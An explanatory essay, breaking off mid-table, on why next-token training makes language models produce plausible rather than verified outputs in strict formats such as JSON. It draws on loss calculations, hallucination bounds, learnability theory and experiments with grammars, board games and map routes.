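# Why next-token training gives language models plausible rather than verified outputs, and what follows for formats with strict validity rules

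## What is the difference between a plausible output and a valid one?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text and writes by choosing likely continuations, one small piece at a time. People read much of what these models write, and they hardly notice a missing comma. The rest goes to other programs, such as databases that load records, compilers that translate source code, and web shops that book orders. These programs need text that follows exact rules, and a single wrong character can make them reject a whole document. But developers first train language models to imitate existing text, which is a different task from following rules. An output can look right but break the format, and it can also state something false while following the format exactly.

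### How a language model writes

In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In their example, the model receives "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability to each possible next word, including 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". Real models work with tokens, each of which is a word, a fragment of a word or a few characters. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but other languages break into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

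Each model has a fixed, finite list of tokens, its vocabulary. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, set out the loop that turns this list into text:

1. The software that runs the model joins the user's prompt to whatever output exists so far and feeds both to the network.
2. The network returns a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
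3. The software picks one token.
4. If that token is the special end token, the loop stops. Otherwise the software appends the token to the output and returns to step 1.

Two common ways to pick the next token are greedy choice and sampling. Greedy choice takes the most probable token, so the sentence above always continues with "all". Sampling picks at random in proportion to each token's probability, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100 and "that" in about 8. Many systems let the user adjust the temperature, a setting that controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. At temperature zero, the choice is in effect greedy. With either method, the standard loop never revises a token it has already appended.

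Multiplying the probabilities of these single steps, through to the end token, gives the probability of a whole text. The textbook's model gives "the" a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (Someya, Svete and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over all strings. Here, "plausible" describes a string that a model of the training text gives a high probability compared with the alternatives. The comparison matters because a product of many numbers below one is tiny for any long text.

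Prompts work through the same mechanism. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a well-trained model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then to "Darwin", because its training data contain many questions followed by their answers. Similarly, a request for a data record makes text that looks like a data record more probable, but nothing in the four steps checks whether the result is a valid record. Mündler and colleagues attribute some of the faulty code that models write to sampling without formal guarantees.

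### What a format is

In formal language theory, a language is any set of strings. A data format is a language in this sense, so a string is either in the set and valid, or outside it and invalid. A language model assigns probabilities to strings both inside and outside the set, and an invalid string can be more probable than a valid one.

JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a text format for exchanging data between programs. Because there are infinitely many valid JSON texts, the format is defined by a grammar, a finite set of rules that determines exactly which strings are valid. *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017) gives the official rules. An object is a pair of curly brackets around zero or more members, separated by commas. Each member is a name in quotation marks, followed by a colon and a value. The whole-number part of a number is either a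 single zero or a digit from 1 to 9 followed by zero or more digits, so `3`, `0.5` and `2.50` are valid JSON numbers, but `03` and `.5` are not. A comma after the last member is also invalid, because commas may appear only between members.

A parser is a program that reads text according to a grammar. The JSON standard permits parsers to accept text that the grammar forbids, but requires programs that produce JSON to follow the grammar strictly. A record with a stray comma may therefore pass through one company's software and fail in another's, so acceptance by one parser is weaker evidence of validity than conformity to the grammar. Text that follows the grammar can still cause problems. The grammar allows an object to contain the same name twice, and the standard only advises against this. Bray reports that many programs then keep only the last value, while others raise an error.

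JSON's grammar covers every kind of data, and a program that books orders needs something narrower. A schema is a machine-readable list of the fields, types and limits that a record must satisfy. The usual language for writing one is JSON Schema, and a schema for a simple order might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "sku":        {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{13}$"},
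    "qty":        {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1},
    "unit_price": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0},
    "total":      {"type": "number", "minimum": 0}
  },
  "required": ["sku", "qty", "unit_price", "total"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The product code (`sku`, for stock-keeping unit) must be a string of exactly thirteen digits, the quantity a whole number of at least one, and the two amounts numbers that are not negative. The record must contain all four fields and no others. *JSON Schema*, a draft standard (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), describes a schema as a grammar whose rules determine whether any input belongs to a set of JSON values. A validator is the program that applies those rules to a finished output and accepts or rejects it. Under the language's 2020 release (JSON Schema, 2020), a record is valid against a schema if every part of it satisfies every constraint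 that applies there, so the validator rejects a record that breaks even one.

### One order record and six tests

Suppose a shop uses a language model to turn customers' emails into order records. A customer writes to ask for three pens with the product code 4006381333931 at 2.50 each. The record the shop wants is:

```
{"sku":"4006381333931","qty":3,"unit_price":2.50,"total":7.50}
```

Such a record can be right or wrong in at least six separate ways. Each failure in the table below passes all the tests in the rows above it and looks ordinary at a glance.

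| Test | What a checker needs besides the output | A plausible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parse test: the text is JSON | The JSON grammar | `"qty":03` has a leading zero |
| Schema test: fields, types and limits are right | The schema | `"qty":"3"` is a string, and the schema requires a whole number |
| Check-digit test: the product code is well formed | The check-digit rule | `"sku":"4006318333931"` has two neighbouring digits swapped |
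| Total test: total equals quantity times price | Multiplication | `"total":8.50` |
| Catalogue test: the product exists | The shop's current catalogue | `"sku":"4006381333948"` has the right check digit, but the shop sells no such product |
| Source test: the values match the email | The email | `"qty":2` with `"total":5.00` is consistent, but the customer asked for three |

The check-digit test works because the thirteenth digit of a barcode number is calculated from the other twelve. GS1, the organisation that maintains these numbers, gives the procedure in *How to calculate a check digit manually*. Swapping the 8 and the 1 in the pen's code leaves thirteen digits, which is all the schema's pattern requires, but the last digit no longer matches the result of the calculation.

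The ordinary schema can't express the total test either. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, points out that JSON Schema has no way to check whether fields agree with each other, so programmers write those checks as separate code that runs once the record is complete. The catalogue test requires a lookup in an outside database, which is beyond the schema's scope because Dusseault and colleagues forbid a validation rule to accept or reject a record on the basis of anything except the schema and the record itself. A shop could copy its whole list of product codes into the schema, but it would then have to rewrite the schema whenever the range changed.

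For the source test, a checker must compare the record with what the customer meant. This is easy if the source is a structured form, but a person or program has to interpret a rambling email first, and that interpretation can also be wrong.

The tests can also conflict. If the customer's email gives a total of 8.50 for three pens at 2.50 each, a faithful copy passes the source test but fails the total test. An output can also pass a later test in the table and fail an earlier one. For example, a record may contain all the right values but have an extra comma.

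### Plausible, valid, correct, verified

Four terms distinguish these cases. Plausible, as above, describes how probable a string is under a model of the training text. Valid means that the output satisfies a stated formal rule, so validity depends on which rule is meant. The record with `"qty":"3"` is valid JSON but invalid against the order schema. Correct means true to the source or to what the user asked for. Verified means that a procedure outside the model has checked the output and accepted it. A record can be valid even if nobody has run a validator on it, and a parser alone can verify only that a record is JSON.

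A model's output can be plausible and grammatically valid but still break a programming language's type rules. Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript whose compiler checks the types of values before the program runs. The program has just converted a piece of text into a number called `num`, and the model CodeLlama 34B continues with the call `parseInt(num, 10)`. This is a familiar way to call `parseInt`, and the syntax is correct. But `parseInt` requires text as its first argument and `num` is a number, so the compiler rejects the program.

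The opposite case, a valid form around a false statement, appears in Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the first author's birthday as a two-digit day and month, and only if it was known. Three attempts produced "03-07", "15-06" and "01-01". Any validator for that date format would accept all three answers, yet the real date is in autumn. (Kalai and colleagues use "valid" more broadly, for any plausible string that contains no error, so a false date in perfect form is not valid in their terms.)

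An output can have defensible content and still be invalid because its form is wrong. Verma's schema required identifiers to begin with a lower-case letter, but for an entity whose name was a street address, a GPT-5.6 model returned `888_7th_avenue`. This renders the name faithfully but starts with a digit. There were valid alternatives, such as `building_888_7th_avenue`, but nothing in the task indicated which one to choose. The model missed a constraint on the first character, and it would be odd to call that a failure of knowledge about the address.

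### The argument to test

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in a very large body of text and the training procedure adjusts the network's weights to make the actual next token more probable. This lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the tokens in the training text.

The argument is that next-token training rewards resemblance to past text, and that the loss includes none of the six tests. Training never parses a record, multiplies a quantity by a price or looks up a product. A model trained this way should therefore produce plausible records, which will be valid or correct only as often as plausible records happen to be.

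For some rules, plausible outputs may almost always be valid, but how often they are is an empirical question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, observes that pretraining shows a model only examples of fluent text, without labelling statements as true or false. Even so, large pretrained models rarely misspell words or leave parentheses unmatched. These errors disappear as models grow because spelling and parentheses follow consistent patterns, whereas no pattern predicts an arbitrary, rarely mentioned fact. By the same reasoning, a model should do well on the parse test, since nearly all the JSON in its training data follows one small grammar, but poorly on the catalogue test if it has never seen the catalogue.

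Developers also continue training models after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear right answer, where the reward can depend partly on a program's check of the whole output. The argument as it stands therefore applies only to next-token training.

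## What does next-token training reward, and how much does an invalid output cost it?

The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability that the model gives to the text in its training data. A format rule can therefore influence training only through that probability, and a short calculation gives the size of the influence.

### The loss, token by token

Let x be a training document with tokens x₁ to x_T, and let q be the model. Taking the logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum:

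```
−log q(x) = −log q(x₁) − log q(x₂ | x₁) − … − log q(x_T | x₁ … x_T−1)
```

Here q(x₂ | x₁) means the probability of the second token given the first. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.77. Using natural logarithms, which give the loss in nats, the losses for these tokens are 0.82 and 0.26 nats, for a total of 1.08 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

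Averaging over documents from the training distribution p gives the objective that Kalai and colleagues state for standard pretraining:

```
L(q) = average of −log q(x) over documents x from p
```

Dividing this by the number of tokens gives the loss per token. The whole-document loss is more convenient here because validity is a property of whole documents.

Each term in the sum depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text. Suppose a training record contains `"qty":3`, and after the colon the model gives `3` a probability of 0.90. The loss is 0.105 nats whether the other 0.10 goes to `4`, which would leave the record valid, or to a quotation mark, which would turn the quantity into a string and break the order schema. The model is trained on the record that someone wrote, never on an invalid record labeled as invalid.

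Real training data contain some broken records, but the calculations below assume the most favourable case, in which every training document is valid. Kalai and colleagues make the same assumption and expect errors in the data to raise error rates further.

Training still favors valid outputs somewhat. The probabilities of all possible outputs must add up to one, so any probability the model assigns to invalid text leaves less for the text in the training data.

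### The price of invalid mass

Let ε be the invalid mass, the total probability that the model gives to invalid documents. Now build a second model, q′, which gives every invalid document a probability of zero and divides the probability of every valid document by 1 − ε, so that the total is one again. Each training document is valid, so each becomes cheaper by the same amount:

```
L(q) − L(q′) = −log(1 − ε)
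```

For small ε, this is roughly ε. If 1% of the model's outputs are invalid, removing them all would lower the loss by 0.01005 nats per document, or about 0.00001 nats per token for documents of 1,000 tokens. The loss would fall by about as much if the probability of one token in each document rose from 0.500 to 0.505. Yet a program that received 10,000 of these documents a day would reject about 100 of them.

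The added loss is much higher for a model that breaks the rule constantly. Suppose the grammar requires 100 colons in a document, and a model assigns each a probability of 0.90 and the rest to invalid tokens. Almost every document it writes will be invalid, and these errors add 10.5 nats per document to its loss. Training therefore lowers the loss a great deal by removing errors on this scale, but hardly at all by removing the last one per cent.

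### What a low loss guarantees

The calculation also works in reverse, from the loss to the invalid mass. No model can have a loss below that of a perfect copy of p. The excess over this floor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL(p‖q). The improved model q′ can't go below the floor either, so the saving of −log(1 − ε) can't be larger than the excess. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the invalid mass:

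```
ε ≤ 1 − exp(−KL(p‖q))
```

If a model has an excess loss of 0.001 nats per token, the excess adds up to 1 nat over 1,000 tokens, and the formula guarantees only that ε is at most 63%. The upper bound is 9.5% for a document of 100 tokens and above 99.99% for one of 10,000. To guarantee ε ≤ 1% at 1,000 tokens, a developer would need an excess loss below about 0.00001 nats per token.

Nobody can check for that, because the floor is unknown. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024) make the same point about a similar guarantee in *No Free Lunch*. They measure the distance between the model and its source as the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of strings. If the source never errs and this difference is at most ε, the model errs with probability at most ε. But the source is unknown, so in practice nobody can verify that the difference is small.

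A developer can answer the question with far less effort by using a validator. If ε, the probability that an output is invalid, were 1% or more, the chance that 300 independent outputs would all pass would be under 5%. So if 300 outputs all parse, the developer has better evidence of validity than any realistic loss figure provides, at least for the kinds of prompts tested.

The 63% ceiling is a worst case that assumes all of a model's excess loss comes from invalid text. A real model's excess loss may have other sources, such as misjudging which of several valid quantities a customer will order. Where a rule makes the next token easy to predict, as with the colon after a field name, a model can become almost certain of that token and give invalid tokens almost no probability, so the real ε may be tiny.

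### When covering the data competes with validity

A model can move probability from invalid to valid strings only if it is flexible enough to tell them apart. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) consider models that aren't. For example, they imagine fitting a character-level n-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous n characters, to LaTeX formulas. LaTeX is a typesetting language in which every opening brace needs a closing one, but the model can't use information about a brace that opened more than n characters ago.

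A careful choice of probabilities would avoid the problem. The model could close every brace within n characters and never put one pair inside another, and all its formulas would then be valid. But it would give a probability of zero to any training formula with nested braces, and a single such formula makes the cross-entropy loss infinite. A model that covers all the training formulas but writes invalid ones half the time pays only 0.69 nats per formula for its errors. Next-token training therefore selects the model that writes broken formulas. (In their own analysis, Hanneke and colleagues cap the loss so that a model may ignore an awkward example.)

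Kalai and colleagues give a smaller example with a trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He". Both prompts end in "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them when choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", and it errs at least half the time.

This imbalance between omissions and errors is a general feature of the loss. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, connect it to the two directions of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source p and the model q. KL(p‖q) is infinite if the model can't produce some string that the source can, and KL(q‖p) is infinite if the model can produce a string that the source can't. Next-token training minimises KL(p‖q), so the penalty for leaving out a valid string has no limit,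 while the penalty for adding invalid ones is only −log(1 − ε).

### From generating text to judging it

How large does the error rate have to be? Kalai and colleagues answer by comparing generation with a yes-or-no task they call Is-It-Valid. Their reduction turns any language model into a classifier:

1. Divide all plausible strings into a valid set V and an error set E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to E.
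2. Assemble a test. Half of the items come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E.
3. For each item, look up the probability the model gives it. If this exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of strings in E, the classifier answers "valid", and otherwise it answers "error".
4. Let err_iiv be the share of test items that the classifier gets wrong.

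The two rates then satisfy an inequality:

```
err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ
```

|V|/|E| is small when there are far more invalid outputs than valid ones. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training text above the threshold.

Suppose, for example, that a person's date of birth is missing from the model's training data. Ignoring leap years, one date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold. The classifier therefore labels every date an error and misclassifies the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The inequality gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, and the model's actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.73%.

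The proof treats strings above and below the threshold separately. The classifier wrongly accepts each error string above the threshold, which adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv. The model generates each such string with probability greater than 1/|E|, so the string adds at least twice as much to err.

The classifier rejects every string below the threshold, so it is wrong there only on the valid ones. If these make up a share b of the training text, they add b/2 to err_iiv. The probability that the model's own output falls below the threshold is within δ of b. Valid strings account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, because there are only |V| of them and the model assigns each at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability falls on errors.

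### Why δ is small after pretraining

Training on cross-entropy loss pushes δ down, which matters because the inequality is uninformative when δ is large. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probability of every string above the threshold by a factor s, then rescaling all probabilities to sum to one. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. For example, if 80% of the training text lies above the threshold but only 70% of the model's output does, δ is 0.1, and raising s slightly lowers the loss. A training procedure that keeps finding such improvements will shrink δ if the network can represent this rescaling.

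A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibration doesn't require much information. In the birthday example the model had none, and δ was still zero. There is also some direct evidence that pretraining produces calibrated models. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's multiple-choice results for GPT-4, in which the pretrained model was well calibrated. They add that reinforcement learning can make models less calibrated.

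### Facts that appear only once

For facts without any pattern, Kalai and colleagues can estimate the error rate from the training data. They assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The singleton rate, sr, is the fraction of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, leaving aside replies of "I don't know". With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to every question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

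```
err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 log N)/√N − δ
```

The idea goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a distribution a sample has missed. If a fifth of the items in a sample appear only once, roughly a fifth of future items will not be in the sample. When a model answers a question it has never seen answered, it has to guess, and a guessed birthday is nearly always wrong. It could reply "I don't know" instead, but δ would rise if it did so much more often than that reply appears in the training data.

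With 100 million training examples, a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound for birthdays is about 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the term containing √N is about 0.90, so the bound is uninformative. For large N the bound is close to the best possible, because the same theorem shows that a calibrated method exists with an error rate of about 20% in this example.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result that did not include prompts or "I don't know" replies. A follow-up by Miao and Kearns, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), focuses on the singleton rate and calibration because developers can observe both directly and change them by choosing training data. The Is-It-Valid error rate is harder to influence this way.

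### Commas are like spelling and product codes are like birthdays

Between spelling and arbitrary facts such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues place a third case, counting. All three have counterparts in the order record.

| How hard is it to tell valid from invalid? | Example from Kalai and colleagues | Counterpart in the order record |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: there is a consistent pattern, and the model can learn it | "Greetings" and "Greatings" | Brackets, quotation marks and commas |
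| Harder: there is a pattern, but the model may handle it badly | The number of Ds in DEEPSEEK | The check digit, and the total |
| Impossible without the fact itself | A little-known person's birthday | The code of a product the model has never seen |

A better model can avoid counting errors. Asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. But reasoning cannot supply an arbitrary fact that is in neither the training data nor the prompt.

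The comparison with birthdays applies only when the model must supply a code from memory. In the original example, the customer's email contained the code, and the model had to copy it. If the email asks for "three of the blue pens", the model has to come up with the thirteen digits itself. Only one of the trillion codes with a correct check digit belongs to the pen. Models that write code have a similar problem with the names of software packages, which they sometimes invent.

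Hanneke and colleagues reproduce a piece of Wikipedia markup, written by a neural network in 2015, that contains both kinds of error. Its quotation marks and equals signs don't match, which a program can detect at once. It also links to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". Hanneke and colleagues had to check to find out that neither page existed.

For syntax, however, the inequality sets a lower bound on the error rate but no upper bound. A model that separates valid from invalid JSON well has an err_iiv near zero, and the inequality then allows any error rate. Because the test samples errors uniformly, a few specific mistakes barely affect err_iiv, even if the model makes them in a tenth of its outputs. Whether modern models write good JSON therefore has to be measured, since it can't be inferred from the theory.

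The basic framework covers only plausible outputs, but a badly broken record may look like nonsense. Kalai and colleagues show that the result still holds if err also counts nonsense.

### Is writing one token at a time to blame?

Kalai and colleagues argue that these errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text. A popular alternative explanation is that they come from writing one token at a time, because a model that has begun a sentence with "Adam Kalai was born on" must then produce a date, whether or not it has one. But the proof by Kalai and colleagues never uses the order in which the model writes. Any distribution over whole strings determines a probability for each next token, so the same inequality would apply to a system that produced entire records in a single step. They also point out that people speak one word at a time. Their analysis ignores the limits of computation,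 though, and they accept that a particular architecture can add errors of its own.

They also reject the claim that all language models must make errors. A model could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never state a falsehood, but by the inequality it must have a large δ, so it would imitate ordinary text poorly. Similarly, a model that returned the record for three pens in response to every email would always satisfy the order schema, but its output would almost never be correct.

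Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether giving up calibration is enough to avoid errors. Using Kalai and Vempala's framework, they assume that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. If at most K statements are true and |U| statements are unseen, each unseen statement has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true, which is tiny. A model will therefore produce mostly false statements if it spreads its probability over many new ones, and will almost certainly produce a false one if it puts all its probability on a single new statement. Under this assumption, only a model that never generates new statements can avoid errors entirely, whether or not it is calibrated.

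Das and Srivastava also ran a small experiment in which the assumption probably fails. They trained n-gram models on 2,350 short customer reviews and compared the share of generated texts that were new with the share that judges did not accept as reviews. The judges were four language models and the researchers, who labelled about 900 texts. For every judge, the two shares rose and fell together.

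Whether this result applies to a format depends on the format's rule. The assumption is reasonable for product codes, since an unseen code that exists looks like one that doesn't. It is wrong for syntax. A record with correct commas and one with a stray comma may both be absent from the training data, but the rest of the data give strong grounds for telling them apart. The result likewise doesn't apply to the database with a calculator, because arithmetic has a pattern that extends to sums nobody has written down.

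### Learning a format from valid examples alone

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) uses a game to study, without using probabilities, whether a learner can learn to produce new valid strings from valid examples alone. An adversary secretly picks one language from an infinite list of candidates and reveals its strings one by one, in any order. After each string, the learner must output a new string, and nobody tells it whether that string is valid. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, all its outputs are new and valid.

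Earlier work by Mark Gold and Dana Angluin showed that learners in this position usually can't identify the language the adversary picked. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that such learners can still always learn to generate strings from it.

The trailing comma shows how both results can be true. Suppose the format could be either strict JSON or a lenient version that also allows a comma after the last member. A learner that has seen a million records without a trailing comma can't tell whether the format forbids trailing commas. But if the learner never writes one, its records will be valid in either case.

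The general algorithm applies the same caution to an infinite list of candidate languages. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes a learner that keeps a chain of candidates that fit all the strings so far, each contained in the one before, and generates from a candidate far along the chain. Eventually the chain includes the true language, and every candidate after it is a subset of it, so the outputs are valid.

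The learner gives up breadth, the ability to produce the full range of valid strings. Early on, it generates from candidate languages that are too broad and makes errors. Later, it may generate from an ever narrower part of the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan asked whether this trade-off was unavoidable, and Kalavasis and colleagues proved that it is for most interesting collections of languages. If learners can't identify the languages in a collection, no system that writes token by token can reach a point where it produces all the unseen valid strings and no invalid ones, even with any finite amount of computation between tokens. This applies even to the regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise. The trade-off disappears when the collection contains just the two versions of JSON, because a complete list of lenient records must eventually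 include a trailing comma.

Even without breadth, the learner may need an enormous number of examples. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same main title, studies how many distinct examples are enough. The difficult case is a pair of languages that share a very large but finite set of strings. A learner that has seen exactly the shared strings cannot safely generate any other string, because every new string is invalid in at least one of the two languages. For context-free languages, whose grammars allow nesting, Arenas and colleagues prove that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient number of examples, even for two grammars. For regular languages, the number is computable but can grow double-exponentially with the number of candidates.

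JSON's nested syntax is context-free, but the results for context-free languages describe worst cases, and the proof uses grammars that encode the steps of arbitrary computer programs. Strict and lenient JSON share infinitely many strings, so a cautious learner can always produce another string that is valid in both.

Wu and colleagues show that a learner that must choose between just two candidate models can't always reliably tell which one produces valid outputs. In their example, the training data fall equally often in two regions, and each model covers one region. Every point in the first region is valid, but only scattered points in the second are. A limited sample looks the same in both regions, and if the learner picks the wrong model, every output is invalid. Learning becomes possible if the learner may output any distribution and knows in advance that the set of valid strings belongs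 to a sufficiently simple family. Wu and colleagues conclude that information about the validity rule has to come from somewhere other than the examples.

Invalid examples can provide that information. Kalavasis and colleagues show that if the learner also sees strings labelled as outside the language, it can achieve validity and full breadth for any countable collection of languages. Hanneke and colleagues had already studied a learner that receives ordinary training examples and can also submit any string to an invalidity oracle, a procedure that answers whether the string is invalid. The oracle could be a compiler for LaTeX formulas or a parser for JSON. The aim is a model that almost never produces invalid strings and fits the data nearly as well as the best fully valid model in a given family.

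The number of questions needed depends on whether the final model must belong to the given family. If it must, the learner can need exponentially many. Hanneke and colleagues compare this task to finding a needle in a haystack, because most answers rule out very few candidates. If the learner may combine or modify models from the family, a polynomial number is enough. The computation can still be difficult, because the method must find the model that best fits the valid examples while giving zero probability to every known invalid one. Kalai and colleagues describe the method as efficient in data but not in computation.

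## Can a model trained this way learn strict rules and keep to them over a long output?

The mathematics of the loss allows both models that almost always obey a format and models that constantly break it, but experiments can show which to expect. In the cleanest experiments, researchers pick a rule they can state exactly and train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models, only to predict the next token in sequences that obey the rule. A program then counts how many of the model's outputs obey it.

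### Learning a grammar from examples

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) uses artificial grammars whose strings contain only the digits 1, 2 and 3. A program makes each string by starting with one root symbol and replacing it with two or three symbols from the level below, following a rule picked at random from a short list. It then replaces each of those symbols in the same way, and after six rounds only digits are left. In the hardest grammar, the median string has 247 digits.

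These grammars are harder to follow than JSON's. A JSON parser can match each closing bracket to the most recent open one as soon as it arrives. In the artificial grammars, several rules can produce the same few digits, and only the rest of the string shows which rule applied. Randomly chosen digits would almost never form a valid string. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that the hardest grammar accepts more than 10^80 strings, but there are more than 10^140 possible strings of 300 digits or more.

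The main models had 86 million parameters (adjustable weights) and the architecture of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They were trained on 4.9 billion tokens of freshly generated strings, which included no invalid strings and no statement of the rules. In the test, the models either generated whole strings or continued the first 50 digits of a valid one, and a program checked each complete string.

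Most outputs followed every rule. In one variation, each digit stood for a set of tokens, much as "noun" stands for many nouns, and the models were given only the tokens. When the sets did not overlap, models that track the relative distance between tokens wrote valid strings 98.9% to 100% of the time. A typical string in this variation has about 300 tokens, so a 99% success rate means roughly one invalidating error per 30,000 tokens.

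The models also kept nearly all of the grammar's variety. Entropy, a measure of how varied a distribution's strings are, was 268 bits for the hardest grammar and 270 bits for a model trained on it. This is consistent with the proofs of a trade-off between validity and breadth, because those proofs concern learners that eventually make no errors, and these models still made some.

Validity depended on the network's design as well as its training. When the token sets overlapped and the vocabulary was small, GPT-2 with its original position encoding produced valid strings 70% to 75% of the time. Encoding relative distances instead raised this to 92% to 98%, with the same data and training objective.

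Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a simpler grammar, derived from a collection of parsed English sentences that average 28 tokens. A model with 135,000 parameters wrote valid strings about 95% of the time, and one with 1.3 million parameters reached 99%. Models this small could not learn the hardest artificial grammar. JSON is probably closer in difficulty to the simpler grammar, since its brackets and quotation marks mark its structure explicitly.

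Nesting depth affects how quickly a model learns. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's training runs, the model learned local patterns first and the outermost structure last. They tested it with probes, simple classifiers trained to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. After 2,500 training steps, probes could identify the lowest-level symbol above a position 99.5% of the time, but the symbols at the three levels nearest the root only 57% to 69% of the time. After 100,000 steps, the figures for those three levels had risen to between about 85% and 94%.

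The artificial grammars all have a fixed depth. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves that suitable transformers exist for the grammars it studies, but those also have a fixed depth. JSON's grammar sets no maximum depth, so success at the depths found in training is weak evidence that a model can handle records with much deeper nesting.

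### Learning the rules of board games

Board games test whether a model can follow rules that depend on everything written so far. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) explains that a model given only a list of moves must work out whose turn it is and where every piece stands before it can write a legal move.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a transformer on move lists from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on an 8×8 board. For each position in games the model had not seen, they checked whether its most probable next move was legal. The error rate was 93.29% before training and 0.01% after training on artificially generated games. To rule out memorisation, they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, which excluded a quarter of all possible games. The model's error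 rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

A model trained on championship games had a much higher error rate, 5.17%. All these figures are for greedy choice, and sampling could produce more illegal moves.

Chess gives similar results. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) describes models trained to predict the next character in written game records. A 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and an 8-layer model 99.6%. Memorisation can't explain this either, because in a sample of 100 games, every game differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

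The Othello experiment removed games from the training data, but the remaining games still included examples of every rule. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) reports on chess models trained only on the 9.1% of games in which neither king is ever in check. A player in check must deal with the threat at once, which makes many otherwise legal moves illegal, but this rule never comes into play in those games.

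These models therefore faced an unfamiliar rule at the first check of a new game. In 860 positions where a player could legally block the check, the models gave legal moves only 0.443 of the probability. Training on replies to knight checks, which can't be blocked, raised this to 0.583. The models had learned something relevant from games without checks. One with 9.7 million parameters preferred a legal block to an unsafe move by the same piece in 77% of comparisons, compared with 56% for a ranking by move frequency.

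The problem was hard to detect from the loss. On the moves before the first check, the model trained without checks had a loss within 0.03 nats of the comparison models' losses. Data formats also have rules that rarely apply. For example, a quotation mark inside a JSON string needs a backslash in front of it, but training data containing only product codes and prices would include no examples of this.

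### Legal turns on an incoherent map

A model can also choose legal next steps without having learned the underlying structure. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 each. A move is illegal only if its column is full, so a model that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of states. Similarly, most tokens in a long JSON string are valid whatever came before, so a model can produce a high share of valid tokens and still mishandle the few that depend on structure.

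Their main experiment used the streets of Manhattan, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. The starts and destinations came from real taxi rides, and Vafa and colleagues generated the routes in three ways:

- shortest paths (120 million tokens)
- shortest paths on maps with randomly altered street lengths, called noisy shortest paths (1.7 billion tokens)
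- random walks through the streets (4.7 billion tokens)

All three models produced a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by replacing the model's turn at random points with another legal turn from which the destination could still be reached. The table gives the share of valid routes.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% | 50% | 75% |
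|---|---|---|---|---|---|
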